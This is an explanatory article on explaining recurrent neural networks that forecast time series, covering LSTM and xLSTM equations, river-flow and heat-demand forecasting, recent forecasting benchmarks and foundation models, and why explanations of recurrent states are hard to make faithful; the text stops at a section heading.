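# Explaining recurrent neural networks that forecast time series, and whether trust in them requires it

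## What is a recurrent forecaster, and what does it mean to explain one?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a computer model that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Like other neural networks, it consists of weighted sums and simple functions, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past data. Forecasters use RNNs to predict retail demand, electricity load and river flow. The predictions are often accurate, but it is hard to say why a network made a particular prediction, since there are no labels for what the weights or the numbers in the state represent.

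This troubles people most when someone has to act on the forecast. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, report a prevailing opinion among hydrologists that models "must work well for the right reasons", and they link neural networks' poor reputation in the field to that opinion. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, go further and say that some tasks are too critical for a model that people cannot understand and therefore cannot trust. Judging that claim requires knowing what a recurrent forecaster computes and what would count as explaining it.

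### The forecasting problem

A time series is a sequence of observations ordered in time, usually at regular intervals, such as the average flow of a river on each day. Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, stress that successive observations depend on one another, so that their order carries information. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, write the task as

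$$\{x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+H}\} = F(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the values observed so far, $F$ is the function that the model approximates, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The horizon $H$ is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches. With daily data and $H = 3$, the forecast covers the next three days.

This formula uses the history of a single series. Many forecasters also take covariates, which are series other than the target, such as rainfall when the target is river flow or price when it is sales. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) separates covariates known only for the past from those known for the future, such as holidays, and from fixed features, such as the size of a river's catchment (the land that drains into it). The recurrent forecaster in *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) needs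 a value of every covariate for the days ahead as well as for the past. On Monday, a river model of this kind would have to use a forecast of Thursday's rain. An explanation that attributes a flood warning to heavy rain on Thursday can then describe the model correctly even if Thursday turns out dry.

A point forecast gives one number for each step, commonly the expected value. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, or a few quantiles of it; the flow should stay below its 0.9 quantile nine times in ten. Wen and colleagues prefer quantiles because the costs of forecasting too low and too high often differ, as they plainly do for floods. Their network minimises the quantile loss

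$$L_q(y, \hat{y}) = q \max(0,\, y - \hat{y}) + (1 - q)\max(0,\, \hat{y} - y)$$

where $y$ is the observed value and $\hat{y}$ the forecast. For $q = 0.9$, a forecast one unit too low costs 0.9 and a forecast one unit too high costs 0.1, which pushes the output upwards. DeepAR instead computes the parameters of a distribution, for instance its mean and standard deviation. Either way there is more to explain than with a point forecast, because the inputs that raise the expected flow need not be the inputs that widen the range around it.

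### From the plain network to the LSTM

The simplest neural networks are feed-forward. They take a fixed window of past values and treat each window in isolation, so nothing passes from one window to the next. A recurrent network adds that link. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018), in *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, give the plain version in one line:

$$h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

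The vector $x_t$ holds the inputs at time $t$, in their case one day's precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state at time $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous day's. Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias $b$, which is a vector of constants. The function $g$ is usually the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The hidden state starts at zero, and every step uses the same $W$, $U$ and $b$.

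Plain recurrent networks retain information only briefly because the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through many steps. Kratzert and colleagues cite a 1994 finding that such networks can hardly retain sequences longer than ten steps. For a river model with daily steps, that would be ten days of weather, but snow, groundwater and glaciers can hold water back for months or years.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, addresses this with a second state. The cell state $c_t$ is an internal memory, and gates control what enters and leaves it. A gate is a value between 0 and 1 that scales how much information passes. One step of the LSTM consists of six equations:

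$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_{\tilde{c}} x_t + U_{\tilde{c}} h_{t-1} + b_{\tilde{c}})$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry of the old memory is kept. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, with values between −1 and 1, is the new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters. The fourth equation adds the kept memory and the admitted content to form the new memory. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the squeezed memory passes into the hidden state $h_t$. Each gate, and the candidate, has its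 own $W$, $U$ and $b$. After the last step $n$, an ordinary layer turns the hidden state into the forecast, $y = W_d h_n + b_d$, with its own weights $W_d$ and constant $b_d$.

A single memory cell is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the old memory is 2, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5, the candidate 1 and the output gate 0.8. Then

$$c_t = 0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.3$$

$$h_t = 0.8 \times \tanh(2.3) \approx 0.8 \times 0.98 \approx 0.78$$

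The cell keeps most of the old memory and adds half of the candidate. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, about 4 per cent of the original 2 would remain after thirty steps. To keep a fifth of it for 150 days, roughly the length of a snowy winter, the gate would have to stay near 0.99. The hidden state can also reveal little about the memory. If the memory had been 4.6, twice as large, the hidden state would have been 0.80 instead of 0.78.

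A simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), has two gates and no separate cell state, and newer recurrent designs change the recipe further.

This arrangement looks familiar to hydrologists. Their own models keep a set of storages, such as snow, soil water and groundwater, and update them each day by a rule of the form $S_t = f(I_t, S_{t-1}; \Theta)$, where $S_t$ are the storages, $I_t$ the day's inputs and $\Theta$ the parameters. In 2019 Kratzert and colleagues pointed out that the LSTM has the same form, with the cell state in place of the storages. But a hydrological modeller chooses the storages in advance and knows which one is snow, whereas the cells of an LSTM hold whatever helped to reduce the error in training. The network Kratzert and colleagues used had only ten cells and five weather inputs, yet by the equations above it has 651 adjustable numbers, none of them labelled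 as describing snow.

### Several steps ahead

The output layer above produces one number. For a longer horizon, one option is to feed each forecast back in as though it were an observation. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, call this the recursive strategy. For a one-step model $\hat{f}$ that uses the last two values of a series ending at $y_N$, it runs

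$$\hat{y}_{N+1} = \hat{f}(y_N, y_{N-1}), \quad \hat{y}_{N+2} = \hat{f}(\hat{y}_{N+1}, y_N), \quad \hat{y}_{N+3} = \hat{f}(\hat{y}_{N+2}, \hat{y}_{N+1})$$

By the third step every input is a forecast, and errors in the early steps pass into the later ones. A recurrent network is somewhat better off than this formula suggests, because its state still holds a summary of the observed past. DeepAR forecasts recursively. At each step it draws a random value from the distribution it has just computed and feeds that value into the next step. It repeats the whole run many times to obtain a spread of possible futures.

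The other option is to emit the whole horizon at once:

$$[\hat{y}_{N+1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{N+H}] = \hat{F}(y_N, \dots, y_{N-d+1})$$

where $d$ is the number of past values in use. No forecast serves as an input, so errors cannot build up in the same way. (One can also train a separate model for each step, which costs more computation and may give a jagged path.) Wen and colleagues built their network in this fashion, with an LSTM that encodes the history and further layers that output every quantile for every step.

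The argument about errors makes the effect of this choice seem clearer than it is. Ben Taieb and colleagues found that strategies with several outputs did best on the 111 series of a forecasting competition, but they used simple local models rather than recurrent networks. Salinas and colleagues feed samples back and saw no harm from this in forecasting. Wen and colleagues report better accuracy than recursive methods, but they credit a major part of the gain to a new training scheme. Practice has moved towards predicting all steps together. Pagliaro and Anzalone call this the dominant approach in deep learning, and *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) uses it for all nine model types, at horizons of 4 and 24 steps.

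When a network outputs all steps at once, we can ask separately which observations each step depends on. In a recursive forecast, the flow predicted for day three depends on the predictions for days one and two, so a full explanation has to trace back through both.

### Scoring a river forecast

Hydrologists usually score a model with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{(y_1 - \hat{y}_1)^2 + \dots + (y_T - \hat{y}_T)^2}{(y_1 - \bar{y})^2 + \dots + (y_T - \bar{y})^2}$$

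Here $y_t$ is the observed flow at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the modelled flow, $\bar{y}$ the mean of the observed flows, and $T$ the number of time steps scored. The fraction compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the mean. A perfect model scores 1, a model that only matches the mean's accuracy scores 0, and worse models score below 0, with no lower limit. If a river runs at 1, 2, 6 and 3 units on four days and the model gives 1, 3, 5 and 3, the squared errors sum to 2 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 14, so the NSE is about 0.86.

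In years not used for training, the small 2019 network scored 0.76 on a river fed partly by snow and 0.72 on one without snow. Kratzert and colleagues consider anything above 0.7 reasonably good. The score squares the errors, so a few days of high water can dominate it. It does not show how the model arrived at its forecasts.

### What one may want explained

People who ask for an explanation of a forecast may have quite different things in mind.

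A duty officer who sees a flood warning probably wants to know which inputs mattered for that forecast. The usual answer is an attribution, which gives each input a score at each time step. If a network reads 365 days of five weather variables, the attribution contains 1,825 scores for a single day's flow forecast, and someone still has to summarise them. *T-MoXAI* (2026) uses the common term "local" for explanations of individual predictions.

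A hydrologist may care more about what the memory stores. Kratzert and colleagues asked whether any of their LSTM's cells rise and fall with the snowpack or the groundwater, and if so, which weather inputs drive those cells. A common tool for this is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from the network's internal state.

Anyone who has to approve a model for use will want to know how it behaves in general. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Petneházi (2019) shuffles the values of one input variable at a time and ranks the variables by how far accuracy falls. *L2GTX* (2026) combines many local explanations into one summary, for models that sort series into classes. But summaries can mislead. For example, warm days may raise a river in spring, when snow melts, and lower it in summer, when more water evaporates. If a summary averages these positive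 and negative effects over a year, they could cancel and make temperature look unimportant.

Finally, one can ask what would have changed the forecast. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, Kinjo (2025) looks for the smallest change to the covariates that brings the forecast close to a chosen target. A shop can use the answer to adjust its advertising. A river forecaster can't change the rain, but it may still help to know that 20 millimetres less would have kept the forecast below the warning level. Kinjo cautions that a single best answer is not generally guaranteed for complex models, so two quite different changes may work equally well. All such answers describe the model, and analysing the network alone cannot show whether the river would have responded in the same way.

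### Post hoc, by design, and faithful

A post hoc explanation is an account, made from outside, of a finished model that was not designed to be understood. A model that is interpretable by design has a structure that can itself be read as the explanation of its output. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods for time series into these two groups. It counts attention, a mechanism in which the network computes a weight for each part of the input and draws on the parts accordingly, as interpretable by design.

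De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, distinguish structural opacity, where one cannot follow how a model computes, from semantic opacity, where one can follow the computation but its variables mean nothing to an expert. In their example, an engineer thinks in terms of overheating and wear, while the model that predicts a breakdown uses hidden states. The hand calculation above is semantically opaque. Every step from 2 to 2.3 is plain arithmetic, but we can't tell what quantity 2.3 represents. De Felice and colleagues argue that a model's internal variables should correspond to experts' concepts, which is more than most people demand when they ask for an explanation.

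Any explanation can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Suppose a network that forecasts river levels has learned to infer the time of year from sunshine, and predicts high water every May regardless of the snow. A hydrologist would find it plausible that the forecast was based on melting snow, but that explanation would be unfaithful. Attributing the forecast to sunshine would seem odd, but it would reveal the model's fault.

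Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and perform well, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models called interpretable by design, treating that label as a claim that needs proof. Researchers had already questioned whether attention weights, one such case, are faithful explanations.

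They also regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. It is more sensible to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Researchers have not settled how to measure even this. They rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, the conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

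### Evidence from classification

Much of the research on explaining recurrent networks concerns classification, in which a model reads a whole sequence and assigns it to a category, such as a normal or abnormal heartbeat. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested attribution methods on LSTMs and other networks and found that the methods generally failed to identify the important inputs reliably. Despite the title, the networks were classifiers, and most of the data were artificial series with two classes. Forecasting has had less attention, as Kinjo finds for counterfactual explanations and *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) finds for explanation methods in general.

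These results from classifiers apply to forecasting only with care. A classifier's explanation concerns the score of one category, while a forecast has a value for every step of the horizon, and each value may depend on different inputs. A counterfactual for a classifier aims to change the predicted class, but for a forecast someone must first choose a target value. Ismail and colleagues tested explanation methods by masking the inputs that a method had ranked highest and counting how many more series the network then misclassified. The same test on a forecaster would have to measure how much the error grows. Both tasks use the same recurrent layer, with the same equations and the same path from early inputs to the final state. A weakness that comes from that path is therefore likely to affect forecasters too, but how badly has to be measured on forecasts.

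## How do recurrent networks compare with other forecasting models today?

Explaining recurrent forecasters matters more if people still have good reason to use them. In 2018 it was easy to argue that they did, because a recurrent network had just won the field's main competition. Transformers have since taken over much of forecasting, though a redesigned LSTM has made recurrent models competitive again.

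### From DeepAR to foundation models

Classical statistical methods usually fit a separate model to each series. DeepAR trains one LSTM on many related series, such as the sales of every product in a shop, so forecasts for a product with two weeks of history can draw on what the network learned from older products. Salinas and colleagues, who developed DeepAR at Amazon, reported accuracy gains of around 15 per cent over the best existing methods.

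In 2018 Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won the M4 competition, in which entrants forecast 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. Smyl combined an LSTM with exponential smoothing, a classical method that keeps a running estimate and mixes in each new observation. For each series the smoothing part tracks a level $l_t$, using a seasonal factor $s_t$ and a mixing weight $\alpha$:

$$l_t = \alpha \frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\, l_{t-1}$$

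Dividing a series by its level and seasonal factor removes its scale and its yearly or weekly pattern. The network learns from many series what remains, and the forecast $h$ steps ahead multiplies the parts together again:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = r_h \, l_T \, s_{T+h}$$

where $r_h$ comes from the network. With a level of 200, a December factor of 1.5 and a network output of 1.1, the forecast is 330. Anyone can read off the level and the seasonal factor, so only the 1.1 is hard to explain. Smyl's entry beat the competition's main benchmark, an average of three simple smoothing methods, by nearly 10 per cent. None of the entries that used machine learning alone matched that benchmark.

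Transformers, which came later, use attention to compare all parts of the input with one another instead of carrying a state from step to step. This lets training process a whole sequence in parallel. Transformers succeeded with language, but their results in forecasting have been mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *StoxLSTM* that simple linear models have outperformed transformers on long horizons.

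Since about 2024, developers have also built foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many series from different fields. They forecast a new series from its history without retraining, which is known as zero-shot forecasting. Most are transformers, according to Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, accepts that these models change how organisations produce forecasts but sees no demonstrated general gain in accuracy yet, partly because many papers compare them with badly tuned statistical methods.

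### What xLSTM changes

A group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, introduced the extended LSTM, or xLSTM, in 2024. *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption* (Wahl, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses that the xLSTM addresses: an ordinary LSTM has trouble revising what it has stored, its memory is small, and its steps cannot run in parallel. The xLSTM has two types of cell, sLSTM and mLSTM.

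The sLSTM changes the gates. Wang and colleagues add a random component to the cell for their own model; without it, the update is

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t, \qquad n_t = f_t\, n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

The first equation is the same as the LSTM's, except that the input gate is now an exponential, $i_t = e^{a_t}$, which can exceed 1. Here $a_t$ is the weighted sum that an LSTM would pass through the logistic function. A new quantity, the normaliser $n_t$, adds up the gate values, so $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of everything the cell has admitted.

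Suppose the old memory is 0.4 and the normaliser 2, which gives an average of 0.2. The forget gate is 0.9, the candidate is 1 and $a_t$ is 3. The exponential gate is then about 20.1, and the new average is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 + 20.1 \times 1}{0.9 \times 2 + 20.1} \approx 0.93$$

A logistic gate would be 0.95 for the same $a_t$, and the average would reach only 0.48. A single day of exceptional rain can therefore replace almost all of the contents of an sLSTM cell. An ordinary LSTM could do this only by closing its forget gate at the same time.

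The mLSTM enlarges the memory from a single number per cell to a matrix:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Each step stores a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$. To retrieve the value later, the cell multiplies its memory $C_t$ by a query $q_t$ and again normalises the result. For example, if the gates are all 1 and the cell stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and then 7 under (0, 1), the memory is the row (3, 7), and the query (0, 1) retrieves the 7.

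Only the sLSTM is fully recurrent. Its gates and candidate depend on the previous hidden state, as the LSTM's do, so its steps must be computed in order. The mLSTM also carries its memory forward, but it computes its gates, keys and values from the current input alone, so a computer can process many steps in parallel. As a result, what an mLSTM cell has stored cannot affect how it records the next input. For example, rain runs off frozen ground but soaks into dry soil. One sLSTM layer can treat the two cases differently as it updates its memory, while an mLSTM network would need several layers to distinguish them.

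### Two benchmarks

Developers of foundation models mostly compare them on two public leaderboards. Salesforce built one of these leaderboards, GIFT-Eval, from 28 datasets with more than 144,000 series. Each of its 97 test configurations combines a dataset, a sampling frequency and a forecast horizon. The main scores are the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which evaluates point forecasts, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses quantile losses to evaluate the whole forecast distribution. The leaderboard divides both by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. A CRPS of 0.48 therefore means that a model's error is slightly less than half the naive forecast's.

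The other leaderboard, *fev-bench* (2025), has 100 tasks. Each task specifies a dataset, a forecast horizon, the dates at which forecasts start, and the columns used as targets and covariates. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. According to *t0* (2026), GIFT-Eval tests accuracy on single series, while fev-bench tests accuracy with covariates. River forecasting more closely resembles forecasting with covariates.

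### TiRex and TiRex-2

TiRex, a recurrent foundation model by Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025), scored better on GIFT-Eval at its release than several much larger transformers. It has 35 million parameters and consists of sLSTM blocks. It reads a series in patches, which are blocks of consecutive values, and treats the future patches as missing data to fill in. Laglil and colleagues point out that this avoids the build-up of errors in recursive forecasting.

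Auer and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component and measured the effect. The version with only sLSTM cells did best, and the version with only mLSTM cells did worst on long horizons. This was good evidence that full recurrence helps.

The successor, *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), weakens that evidence somewhat. It alternates mLSTM and sLSTM blocks and adds attention layers that pass information between series. The model uses 38.4 million parameters for a single series and another 44.1 million when there are several series or covariates. Going back to sLSTM cells alone lowered the fev-bench skill score by 0.26 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and made training slower. Removing the attention between series lowered the score by 9.67 points, so how the model combines its series matters far more than whether it uses one recurrent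 cell or a mixture. The ablations include no version with mLSTM cells alone, so they do not show how much of the full recurrence TiRex-2 could do without.

Recurrence has a clearer advantage in speed. Because the state summarises the past, TiRex-2 can take in a new patch of 32 time steps without rereading the history. Podest and colleagues measured about 15.5 milliseconds per patch at every history length they tried. With about a million steps of history, Amazon's transformer Chronos-2 took 28.4 seconds because it has to reprocess the whole history. The comparison somewhat favours TiRex-2, because Chronos-2 ran far beyond the length it was trained for, and Podest and colleagues acknowledge that giving Chronos-2 only the most recent stretch would narrow the gap. TiRex-2's accuracy held steady over 32 million steps of an artificial series.

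Podest and colleagues also mention an exception that matters for rivers. If the future values of a covariate, such as a weather forecast, change after the model has received them, the model has to recompute everything that depends on them. They say this is rarely a problem because most such covariates are calendars and scheduled events, but a flood forecaster gets a new weather forecast at least daily. Treating the weather as a past covariate keeps the amount of computation constant, but the model then no longer receives the forecast of coming rain.

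Chronos-2 was trained on parts of the GIFT-Eval training data, so the fair zero-shot comparison is with a variant, Chronos-2-Synth. TiRex-2 was more accurate than that variant, with a CRPS of 0.478 against 0.496. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 had a higher skill score than TiRex-2 (47.3 against 45.5), although each model won about half the tasks. TiRex-2 scored higher on tasks whose covariates are known only for the past (43.9 against 42.4) and lower on tasks whose covariates are all known for the future (49.7 against 52.6).

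### Is Reverso recurrent?

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reverso*, obtained a GIFT-Eval MASE of 0.706 with only 2.6 million parameters, close to the 0.697 of TiRex-2. Half of Reverso's sequence layers are long convolutions, which compute weighted sums over the input window. The other half are DeltaNet layers, and these are recurrent. Their memory is a matrix $S_i$ that changes at each step by

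$$S_i = S_{i-1}\,(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^{\top}) + \beta_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The last term stores a value under a key, as in the mLSTM. The bracket first removes a share $\beta_i$ of what the memory already held under that key, if the key has length 1. With $\beta_i$ near 1, the new value replaces the old one instead of adding to it.

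This is a linear recurrence that computers can run in parallel, without the sLSTM's dependence on the previous hidden state. Researchers disagree about whether it makes a model recurrent. Laglil and colleagues call TiRex the only recurrent foundation model to date, while Podest and colleagues list Reverso and another small model, FlowState, among the recurrent ones. If carrying a state between steps is enough to count as recurrence, Reverso is a hybrid with a recurrent part.

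### Who leads now

In September 2026, The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* compared released zero-shot models, including the company's own t0-beta. The table gives the scores from that comparison, but the size of Chronos-2 comes from Laglil and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GIFT-Eval CRPS (lower is better) | fev-bench skill, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 (Google) | 331 | 0.4557 | 48.7 |
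| Granite-PatchTST-FM (IBM) | 385 | 0.4672 | not listed |
| t0-beta (The Forecasting Company) | 256 | 0.4738 | 46.7 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B (Datadog) | 2,450 | 0.4759 | 44.4 |
| TiRex-2 (NXAI) | 82.5 | 0.4781 | 45.5 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 120 | not listed | 47.3 |

TiRex-2 came fifth on GIFT-Eval and fourth on fev-bench. Its CRPS was about 5 per cent worse than the leader's and within half a per cent of the score of a model with thirty times as many parameters.

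The top-ranked model on forecasting benchmarks changes quickly. When Datadog released Toto 2.0 earlier in the year, it announced that the model held the top places among foundation models on GIFT-Eval. On 15 October, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) announced a model with 209 million parameters that ranked first on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, a benchmark of datasets chosen to lie outside the public training collections. Two weeks later, H2O.ai's TimeH2O-v1 took first place on fev-bench with a skill score of 50.8, according to Mitchell's *H2O.ai launches TimeH2O-v1 forecasting model, tops fev-bench* (2026). Podest and colleagues had called TiRex-2 the strongest model on fev-bench with fewer than 100 million active parameters. It may have lost that position too, since Mistral offers Timestral in sizes from 5 million parameters upwards and reports leading results at each size.

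A difference of one place on such a list means little, however. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) calculates that GIFT-Eval can reliably separate two models only if their average ranks differ by about 6.8 places, whereas neighbours on the list typically differ by 0.91. By this standard, TiRex-2 is reliably ahead of Chronos-2-Synth, with average CRPS ranks of 38 and 59. When Podest and colleagues trained TiRex-2 on the same data as Chronos-2, the ranks were 34.7 and 39.5, a gap too small to separate the two models reliably.

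It is also hard to attribute a good score to a model's architecture. Red Hat Research Quarterly points out that training data, training procedure and architecture often change together from one model to the next. Scores also depend on how much history each model receives, which no leaderboard records. Shortening the context of TiRex-2 from about 8,000 steps to 2,000 worsened its CRPS by 0.011, more than twice the gap between TiRex-2 and t0-beta.

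Some of the highest-ranked entries combine forecasts from several models. *RacineCast-1* describes a weighted average of existing forecasts that ranked first when its makers added it to the GIFT-Eval leaderboard of 7 July 2026. TiRex-2's forecasts made up a fifth of the weight. An explanation of such a combined forecast would have to cover several networks, most of them not recurrent.

### Heating and rivers

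Leaderboards pool many kinds of data, so models may rank differently on any one kind. Wahl and colleagues trained five networks on hourly heat consumption from 25 German buildings and forecast 3 and 24 hours ahead. They also computed a naive forecast that repeats the most recent hours. RMSE, the root mean squared error, gives large misses more weight than MAE, the mean absolute error. The errors for the 24-hour horizon are given below in kilowatt hours.

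| Model | RMSE | MAE | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 21.47 | 11.43 | about 2.1 million |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 24.23 | 10.58 | about 5.7 million |
| Feed-forward network | 24.89 | 11.49 | 8,277 |
| LSTM | 24.91 | 11.32 | 71,296 |
| Naive forecast | 24.97 | 11.65 | none |
| Transformer encoder | 29.20 | 13.80 | about 3.7 million |

The xLSTM had the lowest RMSE at both horizons. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which contains LSTM layers despite its name, had the lowest MAE. The plain LSTM did no better than a tiny feed-forward network, and at 24 hours neither improved much on repeating the previous day's values.

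Wahl and colleagues searched automatically over dozens of settings for the two small networks, but chose settings by hand for the larger ones because they took too long to train. The xLSTM's results also varied noticeably between training runs, and training it emitted about 190 times as much carbon dioxide as training the feed-forward network. Still, the xLSTM's lead in RMSE is considerable, and it achieved this without the extensive search used for the smaller networks.

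In river-flow forecasting, the ordinary LSTM remains much more competitive. In 2019 Kratzert and colleagues trained a single LSTM on 531 catchments in the United States, and it outperformed established hydrological models, including models that experts had calibrated for each river separately. Google's flood forecasting system also uses LSTMs. When Liu, Bian and colleagues (2024) tried transformers on the same American rivers, a standard transformer performed worse than the LSTM, especially at high flows, and a modified one performed about as well.

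The leaderboards for foundation models do not overturn this, because they test a different task. A zero-shot model forecasts a series from its past values. The river networks of Kratzert and colleagues use weather data, so they can estimate the flow of a river that nobody has ever measured, which matters because many of the places that most need flood warnings have no gauge.

Recurrent networks can thus fairly be called state of the art for river flow, at least on the evidence up to 2024. For general forecasting, TiRex could fairly be called state of the art in 2025. This is no longer true on either leaderboard, though TiRex-2 still ranks near the top and is much smaller than usual. Its constant computing requirements are also an advantage for long streams of measurements.

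### Explaining the newer models

The papers that introduced TiRex-2 and Reverso evaluate the models by accuracy, speed and memory use. Podest and colleagues came closest to explaining a model when they gave TiRex-2 a noisy copy of the target as a covariate, shifted it in time and measured the error. TiRex-2 benefited from the covariate at larger shifts than Chronos-2 did. This result describes how TiRex-2 uses covariates in general but does not explain any single forecast.

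Older statistical models came with tools for studying how series relate to one another. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe two: impulse responses, which trace how a shock to one series spreads to the others, and tests of whether past values of one series help predict another. They find that these tools do not carry over directly to many modern forecasting models.

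Gradient-based methods could in principle run on an xLSTM as they do on an LSTM, but the results would be harder to interpret. TiRex-2 first rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of its whole history, so changing one old value slightly alters every input to the network. It then compresses 32 time steps into a single patch before the recurrent layers. With daily data, the memory would change once every 32 days, and a method that examined only the memory could not identify which day's storm had mattered. In Reverso, most of the recurrent layers start from a value that already contains information from the end of the sequence. Tracing the memory backwards from the last step to the first would miss this direct path from the end of the sequence. An attribution method found faithful on an ordinary LSTM would therefore have to be tested again on these models.

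## Why are recurrent networks hard to explain?

Recurrent networks are hard to explain partly because the cells of an LSTM have no labels, a problem De Felice and colleagues call semantic opacity. Even if we knew what every cell measured, we would still have to work out how a storm in March affected a flow forecast for June, and several properties of recurrent forecasters make that hard.

### A whole history in one state

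A recurrent network has no access to its earlier inputs. Only its current activations carry information across time (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023, *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*). By the last day of a year, a river model with ten cells has reduced 1,825 weather values to ten cell values and ten hidden values.

The state also has to record when things happened, so ten days of rain and temperature already make twenty quantities. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes small recurrent networks that must repeat an input after a delay, so their state has to hold both the identity and the age of each feature. When there were too many features for a state of only two numbers, the networks tended either to keep a feature at every age the task required or to drop it.

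The network does not store each of these quantities in its own cell. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) note in *Beyond Word Importance* that earlier work on text found a few LSTM cells with a clear meaning, such as one that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks, but could not interpret most of the others.

Information can be hard to find in a network's state even when the network's output shows that it is there. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. Networks with only 48 and 64 numbers in their state repeated 95 and 97 per cent of the sequences perfectly. The researchers then searched the state for a separate set of directions for each position that held the symbol there. They tested this by replacing that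 part of the state with the same part from another sequence and checking whether the network repeated the replacement symbol. It did so essentially every time in a network with 1,024 numbers in its state, but never in the networks with 48 and 64.

The small networks had stored the symbols at different scales. Their gates closed gradually, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Similarly, the number 3.7 can store a 3 and then a 7, but one has to subtract the 3 to read the 7. When Csordás and colleagues took the scales into account, 83 and 87 per cent of their replacements worked in the two smallest networks. A river model stores continuous quantities rather than symbols and may do so differently. Still, a probe that can only detect directions may miss information that a network stores and uses.

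A network's memory may also change form over time. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports that networks trained to remember a sequence held it on a curved surface, which changed shape as they retrieved the items. A description of the memory at one time step may therefore not fit the next.

### Gates mix the inputs

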